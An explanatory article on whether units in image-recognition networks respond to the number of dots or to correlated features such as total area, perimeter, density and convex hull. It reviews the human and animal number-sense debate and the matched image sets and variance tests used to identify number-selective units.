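# Disentangling number from density, area and convex hull in the units of vision networks

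## The dispute over number and magnitude, and how it reached artificial networks

Image-recognition networks are programs that learn to classify pictures using many thousands of simple computing elements called units. Since 2019, researchers have reported units in these networks that respond most strongly to pictures with a particular number of dots. It is hard to show that such a unit responds to number and not to something that usually accompanies it. Psychologists and neuroscientists were arguing over the same problem in human and animal vision long before it arose for artificial networks.

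A unit that responds more strongly to a picture of 16 dots than to a picture of 4 may be responding to number or to any of several other properties that differ between the pictures. If all the dots are the same size, the 16 dots have four times the total area and four times the total perimeter. If they are scattered over a region of fixed size, they are also four times as dense, with smaller gaps between neighbours. Their convex hull, the smallest convex outline that encloses all the dots, is usually larger too, because some of the 16 are likely to fall near the edge of the region. The picture is also darker overall, or brighter if the dots are white. Shrinking the 16 dots until both pictures have the same total dot area removes one difference but creates another, because each of the 16 dots is then smaller than each of the 4.

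Numerosity is the number of separate items in an image, a property that an observer can perceive without counting. A continuous magnitude is any other quantity in the image that can vary smoothly, such as area, outline length, density or spread.

Researchers agree that people can judge numerosity at a glance, but they dispute what such judgements rest on. The economist William Stanley Jevons tested himself on beans in a box in 1871, making no errors up to four beans and growing steadily less accurate above that. For larger sets, accuracy depends on the ratio between two numbers (an instance of Weber's law), so comparing 20 with 40 is about as easy as comparing 10 with 20. Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, review similar abilities in mammals, birds, fish and insects.

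### The case for a sense of number

Burr and Ross (2008), in *A Visual Sense of Number*, proposed that people see the number of items in a scene as directly as they see its colour. Their evidence was adaptation, the temporary change in how things look after long exposure to an extreme case. An observer looked at a fixed point for 30 seconds while a field of dots was shown to one side. A test patch then appeared briefly where the adapting dots had been, a comparison patch appeared elsewhere, and the observer reported which seemed more numerous. After adapting to 400 dots, an observer needed about 100 dots in the adapted place to match 30 in the other. Adapting to small numbers instead made later patches look more numerous. Adapting to 50 dots did not change how a 50-dot patch looked.

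Burr and Ross then tried to rule out other causes. In one control, each adapting square covered 64 pixels and each test square covered 9. If observers had adapted to the amount of ink, the adaptor with no effect on a 50-dot patch should have had about 7 dots. Neither of the two observers showed this shift. The effect was still nearly twofold when the adapting dots had a lower contrast of 12%, and matching the orientation of the elements in the adapting and test fields made little difference.

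These controls did not separate number from density. Every patch filled a circle of the same size, so the number of items per unit of area rose in step with the number of items, whatever their size in pixels. The psychologist Frank Durgin argued that observers adapt to the density of a texture and derive number from it. Burr and Ross compared this idea to a stockman counting the legs of his cattle and dividing by four. In *Vision senses number directly*, Ross and Burr (2010) also had people judge sparse dot patterns under conditions in which density gave no useful information about number, and the judgements were no worse.

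A later experiment by Cicchini, Anobile and Burr, which is central to *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?* (Burr, 2026), tests density more directly. Observers saw three dot patches, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. The odd patch could differ in area, density or both. Observers noticed it most easily when area and density changed together so as to change the number, and least easily when the two changes cancelled, leaving the number at 24. If vision registered density rather than number, a change in density should be equally visible whether or not a change in area offset it.

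Two further findings are hard for any account based on ink or texture to explain. First, thin lines that join dots into pairs make a pattern look less numerous, although they add to its surface and outline. Second, *A generalized sense of number* (Arrighi, Togoli and Burr, 2014) found that adapting to a sequence of sounds alters the apparent number of later flashes, and that adapting to a sequence of flashes alters the apparent number of dots in a still array. A sequence of sounds has no area or convex hull, but the adapting sequences were either slow or fast, so one continuous magnitude, rate, still rose with number.

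Some researchers who accept that people perceive number dispute that they adapt to it. In *Number adaptation*, Yousif, Clarke and Brannon (2024) proposed the "old news hypothesis", that the visual system filters out individual items that resemble what was recently in the same place, and ran eight experiments in support of it. Burr replies that his group found equally strong adaptation when no test dot appeared where an adapting dot had been, and that the hypothesis cannot explain why adapting to a small number of dots makes later patches look more numerous.

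The two camps also disagree about colour. Yousif and colleagues read a 2022 experiment as showing that changing the dots from blue to green eliminates the effect, while Burr, who took part in that experiment, says a significant effect remained. Caponi, Castaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-selective adaptation of numerosity perception*, found robust adaptation in every condition they tested, though it was weaker when the adapting and test items differed in colour, luminance or shape. So even if number is what adapts, the adaptation also depends on other features.

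Recordings from single neurons provide evidence that does not depend on reports of how things look. By 2013 several laboratories had found neurons in monkeys that fired most for a particular number of items, but those monkeys had been trained on number tasks, and the training might have created the tuning. Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), in *Neuronal correlates of a visual “sense of number”*, therefore trained two monkeys to match dot pictures by colour. The pictures held one to five dots, and the number did not affect the reward. When they later added all-black pictures that differed only in number, both monkeys performed at chance.

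Viswanathan and Nieder recorded from 238 neurons in the ventral intraparietal area, deep in a fold of the parietal lobe, and 268 in the prefrontal cortex. For each neuron, they used an analysis of variance to test whether average responses differed with colour, number or type of image by more than chance would produce. In the standard images, dot sizes and positions varied at random, while the control images equated total area and average density across numbers. Firing depended on number in 13% of the parietal and 14% of the prefrontal neurons, against about 1% when the experimenters shuffled the data. In 10% of the neurons in each region, number had an effect and the type of image had none, either alone or in combination with other factors. The responses peaked at a preferred number and declined for smaller and larger numbers.

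This is good evidence that tuning to number does not require training on number. It is weaker evidence that the tuning is independent of other image properties. "No effect of image type" means that the test detected none at a threshold of 0.01, which does not show that the firing stayed the same. The control images also controlled only for total area and density, so total outline length and convex hull could still vary.

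Some number-related neurons have no peak. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, described cells in a nearby region whose firing rose or fell steadily with number from 2 to 32, and reported that size, density and colour did not account for it. The unit in the opening example could be a summation unit of this kind, whose response only rises or only falls as items are added. It could equally be tuned to 16 or 20, and its responses to two pictures are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

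Tuning also does not show that an animal uses the tuned cells to judge number. Viswanathan and Nieder cite an experiment in which switching off part of the parietal cortex impaired choices based on number. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports a contrary result for that sulcus, a fold in which many such cells lie.

### The case for a sense of magnitude

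Leibovich, Katzin and colleagues (2017), in *From “sense of number” to “sense of magnitude”*, start from the fact that two sets of items can never differ in number alone. If the total area is equal, the dots in the more numerous set are smaller, and if the density is equal, that set spreads over more space. Experimenters usually respond by equalising one feature in some pictures and another in the rest, so that no single magnitude predicts number over the whole experiment. This remedy assumes that observers ignore a cue once it becomes unreliable, and Leibovich and colleagues argue that they do not.

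Their main behavioural evidence is an experiment that Leibovich and Avishai Henik published in 2014. Adults compared arrays of 5 to 25 dots, designed so that five continuous magnitudes were almost uncorrelated with number. The ratios of those magnitudes still accounted for about half of the explained variance in both accuracy and response time. Area and spread evidently affected people's judgements even when using them could not help. But number accounted for the other half, so the experiment is evidence against a number sense isolated from other cues, and much weaker evidence against the existence of any number sense.

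Titia Gebuis and Bert Reynvoet go further. By Leibovich and colleagues' account, they recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people watched a series of arrays in which either the number or the continuous magnitudes stayed constant and then changed. They found a brain response to the change in magnitudes but none to the change in number, even when they had told participants that the number would change. They concluded that the brain extracts magnitudes automatically and does not need a separate system for number, which would be redundant and wasteful when magnitudes are nearly always informative. Gebuis and co-workers similarly suggested that the maps of preferred number that brain scans show in the human parietal lobe could reflect a weighted combination of neurons that each respond to a different sensory cue. This suggestion applies directly to artificial units, since each computes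 a weighted combination of its inputs.

Burr cites other scalp-recording studies that contradict theirs. These studies found the brain more sensitive to number than to density, with responses as early as 75 milliseconds after the picture appears. Leibovich and colleagues had already objected that experiments of this type used only a few numbers but a much wider range of areas and densities. Number therefore varies least across the pictures, which may itself make it stand out. If so, experiments that break the natural correlation between number and magnitude are a poor guide to vision outside the laboratory.

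Leibovich and colleagues propose that infants start out able to tell magnitudes apart, learn from experience that more toys usually take up more room in the box, and only then form an idea of number. Kramer and Bressan (2017), in *From 'sense of number' to 'sense of magnitude'*, agree with them and note that Jüri Allik and Tiia Tuulmets had made the same argument 25 years earlier, with a quantitative model. Kramer and Bressan add that no single magnitude gives reliable information about number.

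Number is density multiplied by the area over which the items lie, so an observer who combined density and area perfectly would give the same answers as one who sensed number directly. The two theories predict different behaviour only when the combination is imperfect, which produces errors that follow area, density or some other feature. Success at a number task, even success that obeys Weber's law, is therefore not evidence for either theory over the other. In an experiment that Lorenzi and colleagues describe, bees learned to discriminate numerosity by the conventional method and showed the usual signatures of number cognition, but further controls revealed that they had been relying on continuous quantities.

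### Number first, with biases

Several replies to Leibovich and colleagues appeared alongside their article. *Magnitude rather than number* (2017) objects that they had too little evidence to overturn decades of work. *Right idea, wrong magnitude system* (2017) takes a middle position, arguing that infants already represent number independently, but that number stays more closely tied to other magnitudes, up to adulthood, than even the sense-of-magnitude theory allows.

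The middle view, in its general form, is that number influences judgements of number most, but other features bias them up or down. Much of the evidence from both camps fits this view. In the odd-one-out experiment, number was the most visible dimension, yet people could still detect changes that left number constant if the changes were large enough. In an experiment by Tokita and Ishiguchi, which Leibovich and colleagues cite in support of their own position, adults underestimated the number of large elements and overestimated the number of small ones. Judging by number alone would not produce this bias, and judging by total area alone would produce the opposite bias.

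The strength of the biases depends on the number of items. In *Numerosity perception after size adaptation*, Zimmermann and Fink (2016) used adaptation to make a patch of dots look larger or smaller without changing its density. This strongly affected which patch people judged more numerous when numbers were high, but had little effect when they were low. Burr's group found a related change in the smallest noticeable difference, which grows in proportion to number at moderate densities but with the square root of number in crowded displays. Burr takes this change to mark the point where the eye can no longer separate the items and vision relies on texture instead. In central vision, it occurs at about 2.3 dots per square degree of visual angle.

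Researchers still disagree about whether number or area has more influence on judgements when the two conflict. Nys and Content found that number disturbed judgements of area more than area disturbed judgements of number, and Hurewitz and colleagues found the reverse with a similar task. Anobile, Burr and colleagues (2018) argue in *Independent adaptation mechanisms for numerosity and size perception* that number and size do not share a magnitude system, because adaptation to one is separate from adaptation to the other. The middle view still seems the best supported of the three. On that view, the useful question is how much each feature changes the response of an observer, a neuron or an artificial unit.

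### From brains to networks

Artificial networks entered this debate as models of the number sense. In 1993 Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux designed one to ignore continuous magnitudes. It converted each item into a mark at its location, discarding its size, and then summed the marks. In 2012 Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi reported that sensitivity to numerosity could develop in a network without anyone designing it in, and Viswanathan and Nieder took this as support for their own view. Claims from 2019 onwards extend this to networks that other people had designed to recognise objects.

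A network of this kind processes a picture in stages called layers. The first layer takes in the values of the pixels, and each later layer takes in the output of an earlier one. A unit multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a stored number, or weight *w*, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and in many networks replaces a negative total with zero:

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

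The result *a* is the unit's activation, the counterpart of a neuron's firing rate. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share the same set of weights, called a filter. Each filter at each position counts as one unit, so a layer that applies 256 filters at each point of a 13 × 13 grid has 43,264 units.

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and the network is called randomly initialized. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels name objects, such as "dog" or "teapot", and don't specify quantity, so a trained network, like the monkeys that had learned to match colours, has not been trained to judge number. A randomly initialized network has not been exposed to any images at all. It has no counterpart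 among animals, since any laboratory monkey has spent its life looking at groups of things.

Researchers can run tests on networks that they cannot run on brains. Viswanathan and Nieder analysed 506 neurons, but they could study each one only while an electrode held its signal, and they needed at least 30 presentations of every number. In a network, researchers can record every unit in every layer for as many pictures as they choose to generate. The same picture normally produces exactly the same activation each time, because attention, fatigue and expected reward don't affect it. Researchers can also set chosen units to zero and see what the network then gets wrong, which is far more precise than injecting a drug into a fold of the cortex.

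A network has so many units that, at the 0.01 threshold used in the monkey study, about 430 of the 43,264 in the example layer would pass a test for number by chance alone. Recording all of them also does not solve the problem Leibovich and colleagues started from, because number still cannot vary alone in pictures of dots. A result from a network can show what kinds of response a certain architecture produces, with or without training, but it cannot settle how a brain perceives number.

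### Readout, tuning and invariance

Arguments about number in networks often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that number can be read out of a layer. Researchers test this by fitting a formula, usually a weighted sum of all the activations, that predicts the number of dots in pictures not used in the fitting. Brain researchers do the equivalent with scans. Burr cites work by Eger and colleagues, who used patterns of parietal activity to distinguish individual numerosities despite large changes in features such as density. A successful readout shows that the layer as a whole carries the information, but not that any unit responds to number in particular. For example, if one unit's activation followed the logarithm of density and another's the logarithm of field area, their sum would equal the logarithm of number, although neither unit tracks number.

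A claim about tuning concerns one unit. Its tuning curve is its average activation at each number, and if the curve has a peak, the number at the peak is the unit's preferred number. The curve averages over pictures, so it can look clean even when responses to individual pictures vary widely. A unit might respond most to 8 dots on average but respond more to 6 large dots than to 8 small ones.

A unit is invariant if its response does not change when features other than number do. Invariance is only of interest together with tuning to number, because a unit that gives the same output for every picture is invariant to everything and carries no information. Few responses will be exactly equal, so a claim of invariance needs a stated tolerance, and failing to find a significant difference does not set that tolerance. The claim also holds only for the features that the pictures varied. A unit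 whose response stays steady while dot size changes may still vary with the convex hull.

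## Area, density and convex hull, and what matched image sets can control

Researchers use words such as "area" and "density" in more than one sense, and the choice affects what an experiment can show. For a picture of separate dots, the main features are as follows:

- Item area is the surface of one dot, or the average surface per dot if the dots differ in size.
- Total area is the surface of all the dots together.
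- Total perimeter is the length of all their outlines added up.
- Field area is the area of the region within which the experimenter places the dots. The region usually has no visible border.
- Density is the number of dots per unit of field area. Sparsity is the inverse, the field area per dot.
- Hull area is the area inside the convex hull.

The experimenter chooses the field area, but the hull area depends on where the dots fall. If they fall at random within a circle, a hull through the centres of 4 dots covers about 15% of the circle on average, and one through the centres of 16 covers about 54%.

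If the dots are round and equal in size and the field is a circle, the number of dots, the dot radius and the field radius determine every feature in the list except hull area. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, a study of a simple convolutional network, defines its images this way.

### Why number cannot change alone

The point from which Leibovich and colleagues start, that two sets of items never differ in number alone, follows from two identities:

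total area = number × item area

field area = number × sparsity

In every picture, item area is total area divided by number, and sparsity is field area divided by number. If two pictures with different numbers of dots have equal item areas, their total areas must differ in the same ratio as the numbers, and if they have equal total areas, their item areas must differ in the inverse ratio. So total area and item area cannot both stay the same when number changes. The same is true of field area and sparsity, and therefore of field area and density, since density is the inverse of sparsity.

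A change in number therefore always brings at least two other changes, one in the areas and one in the spacing or spread. No single set of images can control for everything, so experimenters can only choose which properties change and by how much. Between 4 dots and 16, they can quadruple total area and keep item area fixed, keep total area fixed and cut item area to a quarter, or split the change evenly so that total area doubles and item area halves. The logarithmic size and spacing axes in *Modeling the approximate number system* (DeWind, Adams and colleagues, 2015) use the even split.

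*One tamed at a time* proposes another way of controlling dot images and reaches a similar conclusion from the correlations between features. Because continuous magnitudes correlate only imperfectly with one another, removing the correlation between number and one of them does not remove number's correlations with the rest.

Total area divided by item area equals number, so no set of images can distinguish a unit that tracks this ratio from one that tracks number. Likewise, no task can distinguish an observer who combines density and area perfectly from one who perceives number directly. Images can only rule out that a unit tracks a single non-numerical feature, or a combination of features that doesn't equal number.

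### Four dots against sixteen

Total perimeter needs a formula of its own. For round dots of equal radius *r*, total perimeter is number × 2π*r* and total area is number × π*r*². Eliminating *r* gives:

total perimeter = 2√(π × number × total area)

The table shows how the dots change when their number rises from 4 to 16, depending on which feature the experimenter keeps the same.

| Feature kept the same | Item area | Total area | Total perimeter |
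|---|---|---|---|
| Item area | same | 4 times | 4 times |
| Total area | one quarter | same | 2 times |
| Total perimeter | one sixteenth | one quarter | same |

With total area constant, each dot in the set of 16 has half the radius of a dot in the set of 4. There are four times as many outlines, each half as long, so total perimeter doubles. Keeping total perimeter constant would require dots with a quarter of the radius, and total area would then fall as number rose.

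With equal dots, then, total area and total perimeter cannot both stay constant, but with unequal dots they can. One dot of radius 1.93 and fifteen of radius 0.14 have the same total area and total perimeter as four dots of radius 1. But the sixteen-dot image has one dot much larger than the rest, so a unit that responds to large discs would easily distinguish it from the four-dot image.

Spacing is a separate choice. If density stays constant, 16 dots need four times the field area of 4 dots. The hull area also grows fourfold if the hull covers the same share of the field in both pictures. With random placement it tends to grow by more, because the hull of 4 random dots usually covers a smaller share of the field than the hull of 16. If total dot area is also constant, the same amount of ink is spread over four times the field area.

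If hull area stays constant instead, 16 dots are packed four times as densely within the hull as 4 dots, and the typical distance to the nearest neighbour roughly halves. A fixed hull does not constrain dot size. If the dots keep their size, total area and total perimeter both rise fourfold. If they shrink enough to keep total area constant, total perimeter still doubles.

### Three sets of images

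Researchers usually control for features such as area, density and convex hull with several matched image sets, each of which holds different features equal across numbers. The sets first used to find number-selective units in an object-recognition network came from experiments on monkeys.

In *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, Nieder and Merten trained two monkeys to judge whether successive displays contained the same number of dots, from 1 to 30. In the standard displays, dots of slightly varying size appeared at random places within a grey circle. One control equated total area for all the displays in a trial, and a separate control equated their average density. A monkey comparing 10 dots with 16 therefore could not use total area in the first control or density in the second, but neither control fixed the convex hull.

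Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, adapted this design by combining the area and density controls in one set and adding another set to control for shape and convex hull. Their images measured 224 × 224 pixels and showed either 1 item or an even number of items from 2 to 30, which makes 16 numbers. Each set had seven images per number, for a total of 336 images.

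In the standard set, every dot had a radius of about 7 pixels. In the area-and-density set, the dots always covered 1,200 pixels in total, with an average distance of 90 to 100 pixels between pairs of dots. The shape-and-hull set mixed circles, rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and the convex hull was always a pentagon with the same circumference. The table lists which features were constant in each set and which still changed with number.

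| Image set | Constant | Rises with number | Falls with number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average item area | Total area, total perimeter, density, usually hull area | Gaps between neighbours |
| Area and density | Total area, average distance between pairs | Total perimeter, density in dots per unit area, usually hull area | Item area, gaps between neighbours |
| Shape and hull | Hull circumference, above 4 items | Density; also total area and total perimeter, unless the items shrink | Gaps between neighbours |

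Using several sets can exclude a feature in two ways. Suppose a unit follows total area. Its response changes with number in the standard set but should stay flat in the area-and-density set, where total area is constant. If the response still varies with number there, it must have another cause. The second way is to compare the sets at a single number. A picture of 2 dots has a total area of about 310 pixels in the standard set and 1,200 in the area-and-density set, so a unit that follows total area should respond differently to the two. Nasr and colleagues tested for both signs with the kind of analysis of variance that Viswanathan and Nieder had applied to neurons. They counted a unit as number-selective if it showed an effect of number but no effect of set type.

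Neither method works for a feature that rises with number in much the same way in every set. At least two features nearly do this.

### Density in the area-and-density set

Nasr and colleagues kept the average distance between pairs of dots constant in their area-and-density set and describe this as equal density, but that distance depends on how widely the dots are spread and hardly at all on how many there are. For dots placed randomly in a circle, it averages about 0.9 times the radius, whether there are 4 dots or 400. An average of 90 to 100 pixels implies a circle with a radius of about 105 pixels, which nearly fills the image.

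As the number of dots in this set rises from 4 to 16, they stay spread over roughly the same region, so the number of dots per unit of area rises about fourfold. Hull area would have to grow fourfold to keep density constant. The set therefore controls the spread of the dots but not their density in the ordinary sense. Density also rises with number in the standard set, where the image size is fixed, and in the shape-and-hull set, where the outline is fixed. So none of the three sets separates number from density in this sense.

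*Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, a study of monkeys, and *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* also define density as the average distance between dots. This is a reasonable measure of how spread out a group is, but Durgin's objection to Burr and Ross, that observers infer number from density, concerns how tightly the dots are packed. Keeping the average distance between pairs constant does not answer that objection.

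In *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses*, Harvey and Dumoulin (2017) measured the features of five commonly used sets of dot images. The relation between density and number depended strongly on how density was defined. Density over the whole area in which dots could appear was exactly proportional to number, while the correlation between density within the convex hull and the logarithm of number ranged from 0.95 in one set to −0.39 in two others. A single dot fills its own hull, so a picture of one dot can have a higher density within the hull than a picture of several.

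The hull control could not apply to pictures of 1, 2 or 4 items, because a pentagon needs five corners. Those are only 3 of the 16 numbers, but about two-thirds of the number-selective units reported by Nasr and colleagues responded most strongly to one of them.

### Total perimeter

Nasr and colleagues describe no set in which total perimeter stays constant. Total perimeter, calculated from the formula, is about 176 pixels for 4 dots and 704 for 16 in the standard set, and about 246 and 491 pixels in the area-and-density set. It rises with number in both, and it must also rise in the shape-and-hull set unless the items there shrink steeply as their number grows. A unit that adds up the edges in an image would therefore respond more strongly to more items in each set.

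Such a unit would not respond identically in all three sets. The outline of a single dot is about 44 pixels long in the standard set and 123 in the area-and-density set, while the total outline of 30 dots is about 1,320 pixels in the first and 673 in the second. An analysis of variance could detect the difference and reject the unit, depending on how much the unit's response varies between images and how many images there are. Each set has only seven images for each number, which is not many.

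The curves for the two sets cross at about 8 dots, where total perimeter is close to 350 pixels in both. A unit that responds most strongly to a total perimeter of 350 pixels would therefore have a preferred number of 8 in both sets. Its tuning curve would be wider in the area-and-density set, where total perimeter changes more slowly with number. A unit tuned to total perimeter would have the same preferred number in both sets only if that number were near 8. A unit that responded most to 700 pixels would peak at 16 dots in the standard set and would not reach its peak in the area-and-density set.

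A set with constant total perimeter is a more direct test, and earlier studies had used such sets. *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex* used one with monkeys, making the dots smaller as their number increased, and arranged dots in a line in another control. The crow study also equated total circumference in one of its image sets.

Harvey and Dumoulin show how an image set with constant total perimeter can help separate number from perimeter. They scanned eight people viewing five image sets and, for each recording site in a part of the right parietal lobe, fitted one model tuned to number and others tuned to continuous magnitudes. In four of the sets, the logarithm of total perimeter had a correlation of 1 with the logarithm of number, and within any one of these sets total perimeter predicted the responses about as well as number did. In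 the fifth set, total perimeter was constant and could not predict any variation in the responses, yet they varied much as they had in the other sets.

Harvey and Dumoulin then left out the constant-perimeter set and required each model to fit the remaining four with a single preferred value and tuning width. The perimeter model still did worse than the number model, because the same number came with different perimeters in different sets. Comparing sets can therefore give evidence against the perimeter model even when no set holds perimeter constant, provided the data are good enough. The sets controlled the convex hull less well, because its area and outline length rose with number in all five, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.92.

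When total perimeter is held constant, total area falls as number rises, as the table for 4 and 16 dots shows. In Harvey and Dumoulin's set, the correlation between total area and the logarithm of number was −0.89. Dot sizes also become extreme when the range of numbers is wide. *Neural Basis of Number Sense in Larval Zebrafish* used an image generator called GeNEsIS to control convex hull, average distance, total area, total perimeter and dot radius. Each dot had to span more than 5 degrees of the fish's view to be visible, and less than 18 degrees to avoid setting off an escape response. With equal dots and constant total perimeter, diameter is inversely proportional to number, so these limits allow the largest number to be at most 3.6 times the smallest. The escape limit doesn't apply to a network, but covering the range from 1 to 30 would still need a single dot 30 times as wide as each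 of the 30. If the smallest dots were 4 pixels wide, the single dot would be 120 pixels wide, more than half the width of Nasr and colleagues' images.

The three sets cover a narrow range even of the features they control. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network of the same design to name the number of items, using 9,600 images of these three kinds. It was right for 95.6% of new images of the same kinds, but its accuracy fell to 64.2% when the items varied 50% more in size. A network can evidently do very well on the three sets without learning to disregard size.

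### Features that vary at random

Another approach is to let continuous magnitudes vary from picture to picture and aim for no correlation with number over the whole collection. A unit that follows total area would then show no consistent relation to number. The identities still apply, however. On a logarithmic scale, total area equals number *plus* item area, and this leads to a rule about correlations. If σ is the spread (standard deviation) of each quantity on that scale, and ρ is its correlation with number, then:

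ρ(total area) × σ(total area) − ρ(item area) × σ(item area) = σ(number)

The right-hand side is greater than zero whenever number varies, so total area and item area cannot both be uncorrelated with number. Both correlations can be small, but only if the areas vary much more widely than number does. For correlations of 0.1 and −0.1, the average spread of the two areas on the logarithmic scale would have to be five times that of number. A fourfold range of numbers would then go with a roughly thousandfold range of areas. Leibovich and colleagues objected to this kind of imbalance.

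*A neural basis for the visual sense of number and its development*, a study of brain responses in children and adults, avoids the imbalance by giving every feature the same fourfold range as number, which ran from 8 to 32 dots. This design necessarily makes the features correlate with number, so the experimenters must estimate their separate effects statistically.

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, generated 21,970 images in a similar way, with 7 to 28 dots and with size and spacing varying independently of number. Total perimeter still correlates with number in such images, at about 0.95 on logarithmic scales, because number appears directly in its formula. Testolin and colleagues found that total perimeter was the strongest non-numerical influence on both people and networks trained on unlabeled dot images,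 but they caution that its correlation with number may partly explain this. The finding is a reason to take the perimeter problem seriously, but it does not prove that those networks measured edges.

### Features that run against number

An experimenter can also use incongruent pairs of images, in which the image with more dots has less of some other feature, such as total area. In a congruent pair, it has more of that feature. A unit that follows total area should respond more strongly to the less numerous image of an incongruent pair, which makes this a more demanding test than holding total area constant. In 2011, Gebuis and Reynvoet published an algorithm for generating images for both kinds of pair. Testolin and colleagues used pairs in which size, spacing, both or neither were incongruent with number.

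An incongruent pair tests only the features that the experimenter has reversed. The remaining features may still increase with number, and the identities that link the features mean that reversing one can change another that the experimenter meant to hold constant. *From automatic integration to selective control*, a study of how people compare dot arrays, crossed convex hull and dot size with number, using pairs such as 18 against 22. The small dots were 0.20 to 0.30 degrees across and the large ones 0.40 to 0.50. The study lists total area among the features that it kept within a narrow range, but reports it as 2.37 ± 1.30 square degrees, which is not narrow. The range could hardly have been narrow, because an average large dot has more than three times the area of an average small one, so 18 large dots have about 2.7 times the total area of 22 small ones. It would be difficult to tell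 whether a response to these images followed dot size or total area.

### Joined dots

Joining a pattern's dots into pairs with thin lines makes it look less numerous to people. The lines are also a useful control for networks, because they change the number of items without moving or resizing any dot, provided that two joined dots count as one item. *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity* (2018) counts them that way. It defines number as the count of connected components, which are regions whose parts all touch, whatever their size, shape or arrangement.

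If 16 dots from the standard set, each with a radius of 7 pixels, are joined into 8 pairs by lines 20 pixels long and 1 pixel wide, the number of items falls from 16 to 8. Total area rises by only about 6%. The convex hull does not change, because a convex outline that encloses two dots also encloses the straight line between them. But total perimeter rises by more than 40%, because each line adds two long edges. A unit that follows total perimeter should respond more strongly after the joining, while a summation unit whose response rises with the number of items should respond less.

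A still closer comparison uses the same 16 dots and 8 lines but leaves a gap of a pixel or two in the middle of each line, so that each dot has a short stalk and there are 16 items again. The images with and without gaps differ in only a few pixels, and have almost the same total area and total perimeter and exactly the same hull. The identities still apply, so joining the dots halves the number of items, doubles the average item area and halves the number of items per unit of field area. But every dot keeps its size and its distance from its neighbours, so a unit that responds to dots of a certain size, or to the spacing between dots, should respond almost identically to both images.

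The test is harder than the three matched sets in one respect, because a unit can pass only if its response depends on the few pixels in the middle of a line that determine whether two dots count as one item. A unit that responds equally to the two images might still be responding to the number of dots, regardless of the lines, so a failure would not show that it follows area or edges. The images of Nasr and colleagues and those of Testolin and colleagues contain only separate items, so their results cannot show whether a unit would respond to 16 dots in 8 joined pairs as it does to 8 items or as it does to 16.

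## Units that pass the matched-set test for number

Nasr and colleagues identified number-selective units with a two-way analysis of variance, a method that Nieder and Merten had used on monkey neurons. The analysis tests how a single unit's activation varies with two factors, the number of items and the image set.

With 16 numbers and three sets, the 336 images fall into 48 groups of seven. The analysis treats the activation for each image as a sum:

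activation = overall average + effect of number + effect of set + interaction + remainder

The effect of number is the unit's average response to that number across all three sets, minus its overall average. The effect of set is its average response to one image set across all numbers, minus the same overall average. The interaction is the part of a group's average that these two effects don't explain. It is zero for every group if the tuning curve has the same shape in every set. The remainder is the unit's response to a single image minus the average for that image's group.

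For each of the three effects, the analysis computes F, the ratio of the variation due to that effect to the variation among images within groups. The p value is the probability of an F at least that large if the effect did not exist. With 336 images, p falls below 0.01 when F exceeds about 2.1 for number, 4.7 for set and 1.8 for the interaction. A unit counts as number-selective if p is below 0.01 for number and above 0.01 for both set and the interaction.

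In Nieder and Merten's study, 150 of 519 prefrontal neurons (29%) passed a version of this test while the monkeys looked at the first display. Ditz and Nieder (2020) applied the same thresholds to crows in *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* repeats the test in overlapping time windows and requires the effect of number to last for at least 11 consecutive ones. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses the test to select units in artificial networks.

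### How the interaction excludes a unit that follows the hull

Suppose one unit responds most to about 16 items and another responds more strongly to larger convex hulls. The table gives invented average activations for both units, at only three of the numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

| Unit | Image set | 6 items | 16 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows number | All three sets | 2 | 6 | 3 |
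| Follows hull | Standard | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Follows hull | Area and density | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Follows hull | Shape and hull | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The unit that follows number has the same curve in every set, so it shows only an effect of number. The unit that follows the hull also shows an effect of number, because its average over the three sets rises from 3.7 to 6.3, and it shows no effect of set, because its average in each set is 5. Only the interaction between number and set distinguishes it from the first unit. If its curve had the same shape in every set, its response to 6 items would be 3.7 in each, but it is 3 in two of them and 5 in the third.

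The test can miss this if the unit's response varies too much among images of the same group. With seven images per group and a standard deviation of 1, F for the interaction is 9.3, above the threshold of about 3.7 for this smaller design, so the test rejects the unit. With a standard deviation of 2, F for the interaction falls to 2.3, which is below the threshold. The effect of number is still significant, with an F of 9.3 against a threshold of 5.0, so the same hull-following unit passes as number-selective.

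In a monkey, some of the variation within a group comes from noise in the neuron's responses, but in a network all of it normally comes from the positions, sizes and shapes of the items. A unit that is very sensitive to the positions of the dots therefore has a large residual variance. This makes an effect of image set harder to detect, so the test can miss the unit's sensitivity to another irrelevant feature.

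The threshold of 0.01 also makes the test strict about the effect of number, which a unit has to show, but lenient about the other two effects, which it has to avoid. A unit whose interaction has a p value of 0.03 passes here, but would fail under the more usual threshold of 0.05.

### What Nasr and colleagues found

Nasr and colleagues built a network with eight convolutional layers and five pooling layers, which shrink the previous layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. They trained it on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs labelled with 1,000 object categories. The trained network correctly classified 49.9% of 50,000 new photographs, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. They then removed the part that classifies objects, ran the 336 dot images through the remaining layers, and recorded the activations in the final remaining layer.

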